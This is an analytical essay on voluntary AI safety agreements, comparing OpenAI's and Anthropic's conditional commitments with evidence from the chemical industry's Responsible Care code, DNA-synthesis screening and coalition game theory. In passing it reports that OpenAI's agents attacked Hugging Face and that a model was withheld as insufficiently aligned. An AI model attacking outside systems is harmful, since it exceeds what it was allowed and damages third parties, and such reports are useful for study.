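Suppose that an inspection each quarter detects a breach with probability *a*, and wrongly reports one with probability *e* when everyone has complied. Any report ends the agreement for good. Complying then pays if

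*d*(*a* − *e*)(*R* − *P*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d* + *de*).

With the original payoffs and *d* = 0.776, this simplifies to *a* − 2*e* ≥ 0.29. An inspection that catches 60% of breaches meets this condition if it wrongly accuses someone 5% of the time, but not 20% of the time. False accusations count twice because they make honesty less rewarding compared with cheating and also shorten the life of the agreement.

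Permanent punishment is therefore a poor choice for a body that makes mistakes. Punishment can be shorter if the body detects cheating sooner. If there are no false accusations and detection takes one quarter, two quarters of punishment are enough to deter cheating. If detection takes two quarters, the punishment must last five quarters, which is the length of the average race in the example. Askell and colleagues also see value in some forgiveness, since it can stop one error or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

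### What a body can change, and what it can't

A self-regulatory body has most control over the detection lag. It could shorten the lag by placing inspectors inside companies, setting deadlines for reporting incidents, or requiring safety-test records that are hard to fake afterwards. It wouldn't need the power to fine anyone, but members would have to let the inspectors in.

A self-regulatory body can also make breaches easier to recognise. Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so the other developers don't know when to respond. "Test every new model for 30 days before release" is much clearer than "take adequate precautions". But a clear rule is easier to satisfy in form only, for example by running 30 days of useless tests. The Frontier Model Forum's trial of its jailbreak ratings checks whether different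 assessors reach similar scores. This is useful because assessors who disagree will produce false accusations.

A body can protect members from complying alone by making a rule take effect only once all of them have signed it. This solves much of the problem in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to comply as long as the others do, but it only delays cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the others do.

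A self-regulatory body has little control over the value of winning, which depends on customers, investors and the technology itself, or over the chance that the race will end soon. A fine would reduce the gain from cheating, but the body would usually need legal power to enforce it.

The condition must also hold for each member separately, no matter how many members the agreement needs to survive. A struggling developer that sees only a 60% chance of still competing next quarter has a *d* of 0.58. It would cheat if the detection lag were two quarters, even though its stronger rivals would comply.

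### Company promises that depend on rivals

Developers have made promises about how they will respond to rivals without any body to coordinate them. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Askell and colleagues cite this as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. If others believed the promise, it would make the race less dangerous near the end, when the temptation to cheat is strongest. More recent promises mostly cover what a company will do if its rivals are careless.

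**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models with High or Critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI may reduce those safeguards if another developer releases such a model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", and may then make the change only if:

- in its own assessment, the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
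- it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment";
- it will keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and provide evidence that they are.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It fits the assurance game in one respect, because OpenAI starts by complying and reconsiders only if a rival doesn't. But a developer in that game would respond to a careless rival by cheating too, whereas OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the rival. The requirement to confirm the facts reduces the risk of a false accusation, and the public announcement lets other developers learn of the change at once.

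OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival. If its safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and the rival's rate 2, it could drop to 3. The limit on overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless, because a second unprotected model adds less danger when criminals already have access to one. The clause also has no provision for raising the safeguards again if the rival improves.

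OpenAI's safety framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026 and puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of its computing. A rival without such monitoring would avoid that overhead. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

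Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if those measures weren't ready in time. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change, says that earlier versions always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

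Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and makes its main commitments to delay depend on competitors. Two of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce in one year as much AI progress as two years did at the 2018–2024 pace.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
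| Its rivals are careful | It has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | To "make a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

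The promise to match careful rivals is almost exactly the assurance game, because Anthropic will comply if it has good evidence that everyone else does. The promise to delay when it is ahead applies when Anthropic would lose little by waiting, because no rival is close enough to take advantage. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals that are careless or impossible to judge, where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

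Anthropic (2026) has since clarified, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it can still choose to pause in such a race. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments do not cover. But rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause, because it is free not to. Version 3.4 also requires approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

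Anthropic's reason for changing the policy doesn't show which game it is in. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive made the same point to *TIME*, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, about not making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both arguments are about the disadvantage of complying alone, which is the worst result in either game. The games differ in whether a developer would cheat when all its rivals comply.

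Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals implies that it wouldn't drop its own precautions while they kept theirs. But this is weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would benefit from making the same promise, which requires nothing of the company until its condition is met. That condition is hard to meet with several rivals. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five rivals was being careful, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be only 59% sure that all five were. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk management.

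A self-regulatory body could help rivals keep a safety agreement. Anthropic's policy suggests that, in the short run, independent bodies such as auditors could review developers' safety arguments. If a reviewer that Anthropic trusted approved every competitor's safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or delay. Until then, a single careless outsider could weaken both OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises, since OpenAI would be free to consider lowering its safeguards and Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors were careful.

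### What the pauses of late 2026 suggest

Both companies then held back, though no agreement required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explained that the company was pausing some internal training and withholding models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI did not make either step conditional on what its rivals did.

Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and called it significant given the fierce competition between American companies. If the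 race was that close, Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead probably didn't apply.

It is hard to explain why both companies held back if they were in a prisoner's dilemma and gave no thought to the future. They may gain more from their own caution than the example assumes, or each may have expected the other to hold back too. The order of events fits the assurance game, since OpenAI had already shown restraint when Anthropic announced its delay. But OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which gave it a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

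Amodei has proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. The gap suggests that the company would accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too, though the two rules may not cover the same models and the 14-day wait is only an experiment.

Anthropic may extend the six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival launches a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends the delay, that will be better evidence that it is willing to wait alone than any clause in its policy.

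## Do voluntary codes change what companies do?

A few months of pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are too short a record to tell whether companies keep safety promises that become expensive. The American chemical industry has a much longer record. Its main trade association adopted a safety and environmental code in 1989, when the government was already collecting data on toxic emissions from individual plants, so economists could compare companies that had committed to the code with companies that hadn't.

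### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people near chemical plants distinguished one company from another.

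The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and dealing with neighbours.

The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never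 done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took their figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report emissions if they handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

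King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Large plants emit more than small ones, so King and Lenox also estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

Members were dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

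Companies choose whether to join, which can bias this comparison. A company whose plants are unusually hard to clean up might join to get help, and its slow progress would then have nothing to do with the code. To address this, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies, but it relies on the few that joined or left during the study. In this second comparison, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. Their evidence that the code did no measurable good is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm.

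Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, instead looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that would push a company to join but would not otherwise change emissions at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect emissions. If plants whose owners joined for this kind of reason pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the code is the likely cause. Some companies have only one plant, so the study also used other instruments, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before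 the code existed.

The published study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out nearly four years of that decline.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version of the study, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found a 7–9% increase in air pollution, but only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average. The method also assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow used in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the two plants would not be independent. But that would make members look cleaner, so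 it probably can't explain why they looked dirtier.

King and Lenox suggest that a pollution code could increase pollution because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a company can point to the code as evidence that it took care. If membership also persuades campaigners and officials to leave the company alone, the company has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

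The results for accidents are much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents. The true effect could be much smaller than 69%, but both estimates show an improvement.

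Accidents and emissions may differ because of who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A code that spreads good practice can work without penalties if companies benefit from following it. If this explanation is right, a voluntary AI code should do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models than to prevent customers from using those models to hurt others.

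### Why the worst performers may be the keenest to join

Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the companies with the worst records because they gain most from its good name. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the code's good name | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of following the code | 1 | 7 |
| Gain from joining and following it | +1 | −2 |
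| Gain from joining and ignoring it | +2 | +5 |

A careless company values the good reputation that comes from joining a code more than a careful company does, because it is in more danger of lawsuits and inspections. It would also have to spend more to meet the code, because its practices fall further short. Only the careful company would join if members had to follow the code, but if nobody checks, both join and the careless company gains more.

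Now suppose that the body audits its members and publicly expels any that ignore the code. Expulsion would cost the careless company 10 units, because everyone would learn about its record. If the chance of expulsion is *q*, joining pays only when

5(1 − *q*) > 10*q*,

which means that *q* must be below one third. The auditors don't have to catch every careless member to keep such companies out. But if the body never expels anyone, *q* is zero, however good its auditors are.

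Some evidence suggests that expulsion makes this difference. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox offers expulsion only as a likely explanation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

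Adverse selection could also destroy a self-regulatory body. As careless companies join, the body's reputation suffers, and careful members may leave to protect their own. King and Lenox looked for this pattern in Responsible Care and did not find it. The companies that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 were much like the existing members.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, kept its members during the 1990s without making them cut pollution any faster. Lenox thinks leading companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed, and tolerated members that did nothing, because they had so much to lose if the industry's reputation collapsed.

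### What outside auditors added

In 2002, the association announced a new management system and compulsory certification by independent auditors, according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so following the code no longer set a company apart. Certification began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete audits of their headquarters and some of their plants, and they must renew the certificate every three years.

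Andrew King, whose research with Lenox had criticised the old programme, welcomed the changes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry also replaced the programme's leaders and designed a way to discipline non-compliant companies. He thought his more recent research suggested these steps were helping.

Later studies of certification were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant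 effect on accidents. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but it clearly didn't make the programme much more effective.

The results may have been disappointing because the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no limit on emissions. Similarly, if an AI auditor checked only that a developer had a safety framework and a committee to review it, the developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

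Outside audits have a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Responsible Care modelled its certification on this standard, and both cover management systems rather than emissions. In a review of earlier research, Vidovic and colleagues describe Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic studies. Using different methods, both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, though a 2005 study by King and colleagues found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Potoski and Prakash's results suggest that audits can improve behaviour even when the public never sees the findings.

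The difference may be because ISO 14001 is optional, whereas the chemical association required every member to be certified. Managers who choose an audit may be more willing to act on its findings. If so, audits that a self-regulatory body makes compulsory may not work as well as they did for volunteers.

### A reputation that rivals share

Competing chemical companies created Responsible Care even though each could have benefited from the others' efforts without joining. King, Lenox and Michael Barnett describe a shared reputation as a commons, like a pasture that any farmer can overgraze. After Bhopal, other chemical companies' shares lost value along with Union Carbide's. In their 2008 study of the industry, Barnett and King treat this shared damage as the reason for cooperating. Their explanation also fits Nash's observation that American trade associations have imposed environmental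 codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

King reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. This seems to have given companies a good reason to keep the programme going, even though some members contributed little.

King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its industry's shared reputation by changing public opinion, without reducing pollution. Fishermen can't protect a shared fishery this way, because a good reputation doesn't restore fish stocks. Share prices can rise because of either real improvement or better public relations, so higher prices are poor evidence that a code works.

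Lenox suggests that companies share a reputation mainly because outsiders can't tell the good performers from the bad. Public information about each company would give companies a stronger reason to improve their own records. It would also give them less reason to join a common programme, because a careful company would suffer less for a careless one.

Frontier developers probably share less of a reputation than chemical companies did in the 1980s. There are only a few of them, and most have famous products, so people can more easily blame the company responsible for an accident. They still have a common interest in avoiding new laws.

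### DNA makers that check their customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a danger more like an AI developer's, because the harm would come from a customer. A laboratory can send one of these companies a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post, so a criminal could try to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009, a group of competing makers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to check who their customers are and to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity.

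Software can make the comparison cheaply, but harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist has to check the doubtful matches. The member pays for the specialist's time, and an honest but impatient customer may go to a competitor that doesn't screen. Few orders resemble anything dangerous, so screening adds little expense or delay to most of them. That makes the agreement much easier to keep than one that delays every new AI model by a month.

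The 80% figure makes the protection sound better than it is. Suppose members stop 95% of dangerous orders and outsiders stop none. If criminals chose their suppliers at random, in proportion to capacity, the consortium would stop 76% of dangerous orders. But criminals who know which companies don't screen will order from those companies, and the consortium will stop almost none of their orders.

An outsider that sells DNA without checks can undo the work of every member. So can an AI developer that sells a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, if anyone can use it without safeguards. The chemical industry is different, because a non-member's plant doesn't pollute more when Dow cleans up its own. A body that wants to prevent deliberate misuse therefore needs nearly all the capable suppliers to take precautions, while one that wants to prevent accidents can do some good with only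 half of them.

### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models before release. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes.

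Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as "protecting children".

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They varied just as widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
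| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI to address major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding people who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking content is high partly because half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images and mostly received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

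Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for how well companies protect their weights, because the data contain conflicting scores for Palantir. Both averages are poor, though some companies may have kept quiet about good security to avoid helping thieves.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than all ten non-members, with averages of 74% and 41%. Membership may not explain the difference, because the Forum's members are the largest developers of advanced models and might have scored well without it. A simple comparison of chemical companies has the same weakness. Amazon and Meta had also belonged for only seven months when the scoring period ended. Some of the commitments made little sense for other companies, such as those that mostly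 don't develop models. The scoring also slightly favoured members, because one of the 30 points went largely to companies in the Forum.

A company can also score well without changing its behaviour, because Wang and colleagues did not check whether it was already doing the same things before it made the commitments. They gave credit for a useful step even when other parts of the company's business worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. But a company that kept a promise and published nothing about it got no point.

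Companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce counted a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as meeting them and require regular public reports.

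Even a good company report would mostly show what the company wanted to disclose, and so would a published safety framework. Researchers could check the chemical industry's promises under Responsible Care, its voluntary code, because the law required plants to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined. A comparable record for AI would list when each developer, member or not, finished its safety tests, what the tests found and when it released the model. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of conduct than a high score for its documents, because the decision kept a product off the market.

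## Does cooperation need a dominant member?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the revenue from the model, but every developer benefits if the decision prevented an accident. A company will make such a sacrifice out of self-interest if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Few companies benefit that much, so some economists and political scientists have argued that cooperation depends on one member big enough to bear the cost.

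### The case for a leader

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay the full cost of providing it. For example, a shipping company that owns half the boats in a harbour might build a lighthouse by itself, and the other boats would use the light for free. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice whether the others contribute. Olson thought such a group might provide the benefit, but only with some coordination. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are few enough to be at least an intermediate group.

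Olson also noticed that the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. It provides as much of the benefit as it wants for itself, which often leaves the smaller members with little reason to add anything.

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, applied similar reasoning to countries in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He thought the Depression was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Such a country would have bought goods that others couldn't sell, kept lending abroad, and supplied cash during banking panics. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but was unwilling. Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, the view that a stable international order needs one dominant state, or hegemon.

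The equivalent in AI would be a rich developer with a long lead. It could delay its own models without losing that lead, give its safety tools to rivals, and send them warnings without needing any in return.

### The case that a group can manage without one

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes institutions easier to create, but argued that they can outlast its dominance. Countries keep an institution because it makes new agreements easier to negotiate and helps them see who is complying. Replacing it would be hard, so it can be worth keeping even when its members would no longer make the effort to found it.

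Keohane's argument partly fits the FMF, because companies that let its information-sharing agreement lapse would have to repeat about a year of work. But the FMF has never had a dominant member to lose, so its survival doesn't test the argument. The argument is also less encouraging for the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), because they still have to create their institution.

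Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) is relevant to competing AI developers because it argues that two or three states can together take the place of a dominant one, if they gain more than they contribute and each knows that the arrangement would fail without it. A dominant state's decline can even make other states more willing to contribute, because they can no longer rely on it to do so. Snidal also doubted that dominant states are always generous, since they may force weaker ones to support an order that mainly serves the dominant state's interests.

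### How large a coalition can hold together?

In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and three other economists published a test of whether a group like Snidal's will last. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They were studying cartels, where a company that stays out gets the high price without having to limit its own sales. Scott Barrett used the same test for environmental treaties in 1994, because a country that stays out still enjoys the cleaner air.

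In an example with six identical developers, a safety effort takes 10 units from the developer that makes it and gives 4 to every developer, including that one. A developer that acts alone therefore loses 6. The table shows what happens if several agree to act together, and what a member would get by leaving.

| Members making the effort | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
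|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 20 |

Three is the smallest group that gains by acting together. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fourth member would get 6 but could get 12 by leaving, because the remaining three would still find it worthwhile to continue. Outsiders would stay out for the same reason, so the coalition stays at three.

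The six developers gain 42 units in total, half of the 84 they would gain if all six acted. The three that do the work gain 2 each, while the other three gain 12 each. Each developer would therefore prefer the others to form the coalition, which may delay its start.

The coalition also depends on the remaining members being willing to stop cooperating if one leaves. If two of them would carry on at a loss out of principle, the third could leave and get 8 instead of 2. A developer that is careful whatever its rivals do is good for safety, but it gives its partners less reason to stay.

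Barrett found that many countries may join a treaty that achieves little more than they would have achieved without it, but few will join when the possible gains are large. We can see why by keeping the cost in the example at 10 and changing the benefit of each effort.

| Benefit of one effort to each developer | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain | Total gain if all six acted |
|---|---|---|---|
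| 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 42 | 84 |
| 6 | 2 | 52 | 156 |

When an effort brings each developer only 2 units, five developers acting together would only break even, so they gain from acting only if all six act. Nobody leaves, as long as the other five would then stop rather than continue for no gain. When an effort brings each developer 6 units, two developers acting together can cover their costs, and the other four free ride. A self-regulatory body that every developer has joined may therefore produce very little.

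Now suppose that one of the original six gains 11 from its own effort, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose after an accident. It acts even if no one else does, since 11 is more than the 10 it pays. It then nets 1, and each of the others gets 4. Olson calls such a group privileged. But the dominant developer can't credibly threaten to stop unless the others help, because it is better off acting either way.

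The dominant developer could instead pay its rivals to act. If it gained 11 units from each developer's effort, it could offer each rival slightly more than 6 units, enough to cover the rival's loss from acting. It would keep almost 5 units per rival, and all six developers would act. It might provide testing tools or computing power instead of money. This arrangement comes closer to Kindleberger's leader, which bears extra costs to keep everyone else cooperating.

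### What the example leaves out

Real developers aren't identical. If two of the six were larger and gained 6 from every effort, they could form a coalition without the other four. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without involving other companies, though neither gave up much by doing so. Developers also interact repeatedly, so if one leaves a coalition, the others can respond at the next release.

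Members may also receive benefits that outsiders don't. In the original example, a developer that leaves a coalition of four or more saves the 10 units its effort cost and loses the 4 units its effort brought it, for a net gain of 6. A members-only benefit worth more than 6 units would therefore keep all six developers in.

The FMF's warnings about jailbreaks are a benefit of this kind. Its plan to share some of them with outsiders should make everyone safer, but it would also give outsiders less reason to join. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered more by giving its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any public model, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. However, only a company that is ahead of its competitors can offer members a better model than the public can buy.

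Customers can have the same effect. If banks and government departments bought AI only from members, a developer that expected to lose more than 6 units of sales by leaving would stay. The body wouldn't have to pay for this incentive, but customers would have to believe that membership meant something. The chemical industry's experience suggests they would have less reason to if the body never expelled anyone.

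### Is any developer dominant in 2026?

The best sign of dominance in Olson's sense would be a developer that could delay a release without serious loss, whatever its rivals did. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic seemed close to this position. OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear edge. He suggested that Anthropic release nothing stronger until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its best models or another company caught up.

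That exception shows that one new release could have ended the lead. Google and Meta then released new models, Argon and Wonder. In a later post, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi thought these might make both companies stronger competitors, though it was too early to be sure. When Anthropic did pause at the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the competition as fierce.

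Some developers also own parts of others. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A developer has slightly less reason to free ride on a company it partly owns. In the original example, a developer that leaves a coalition of four gains 6 units, and each remaining member loses 4. If the developer owned 27% of one of those members, it would bear about 1.1 units of that member's loss and still gain 4.9 by leaving.

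The largest developers have not been able to settle the rules for the industry either. The White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private AI regulator, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The plan reportedly stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry first.

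Frontier AI in late 2026 has several nearly equal developers, and the lead changes among them, so it is closer to Snidal's small group than to Kindleberger's single leader. The fact that three companies are planning SAFA doesn't confirm the example, because its numbers are invented and different ones would have given a different answer.

### Who has joined what

Apart from the FMF and the SAFA working group, developers have signed two agreements with governments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six American companies, signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit named the companies at the time. The Paris call is a declaration on AI safety that companies and governments signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

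| Company | FMF | SAFA working group | Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | No | No | No | Yes |
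| Sakana AI | No | No | No | Lists differ |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including Sakana AI, and six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra countries but not the missing company. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also include verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version doesn't.

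Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four columns. Every column lacks at least one of the seven main American developers, and none includes a Chinese company. There are several overlapping coalitions rather than a single one.

Developers that signed the Paris call promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. Their commitment to support testing by independent evaluators is weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

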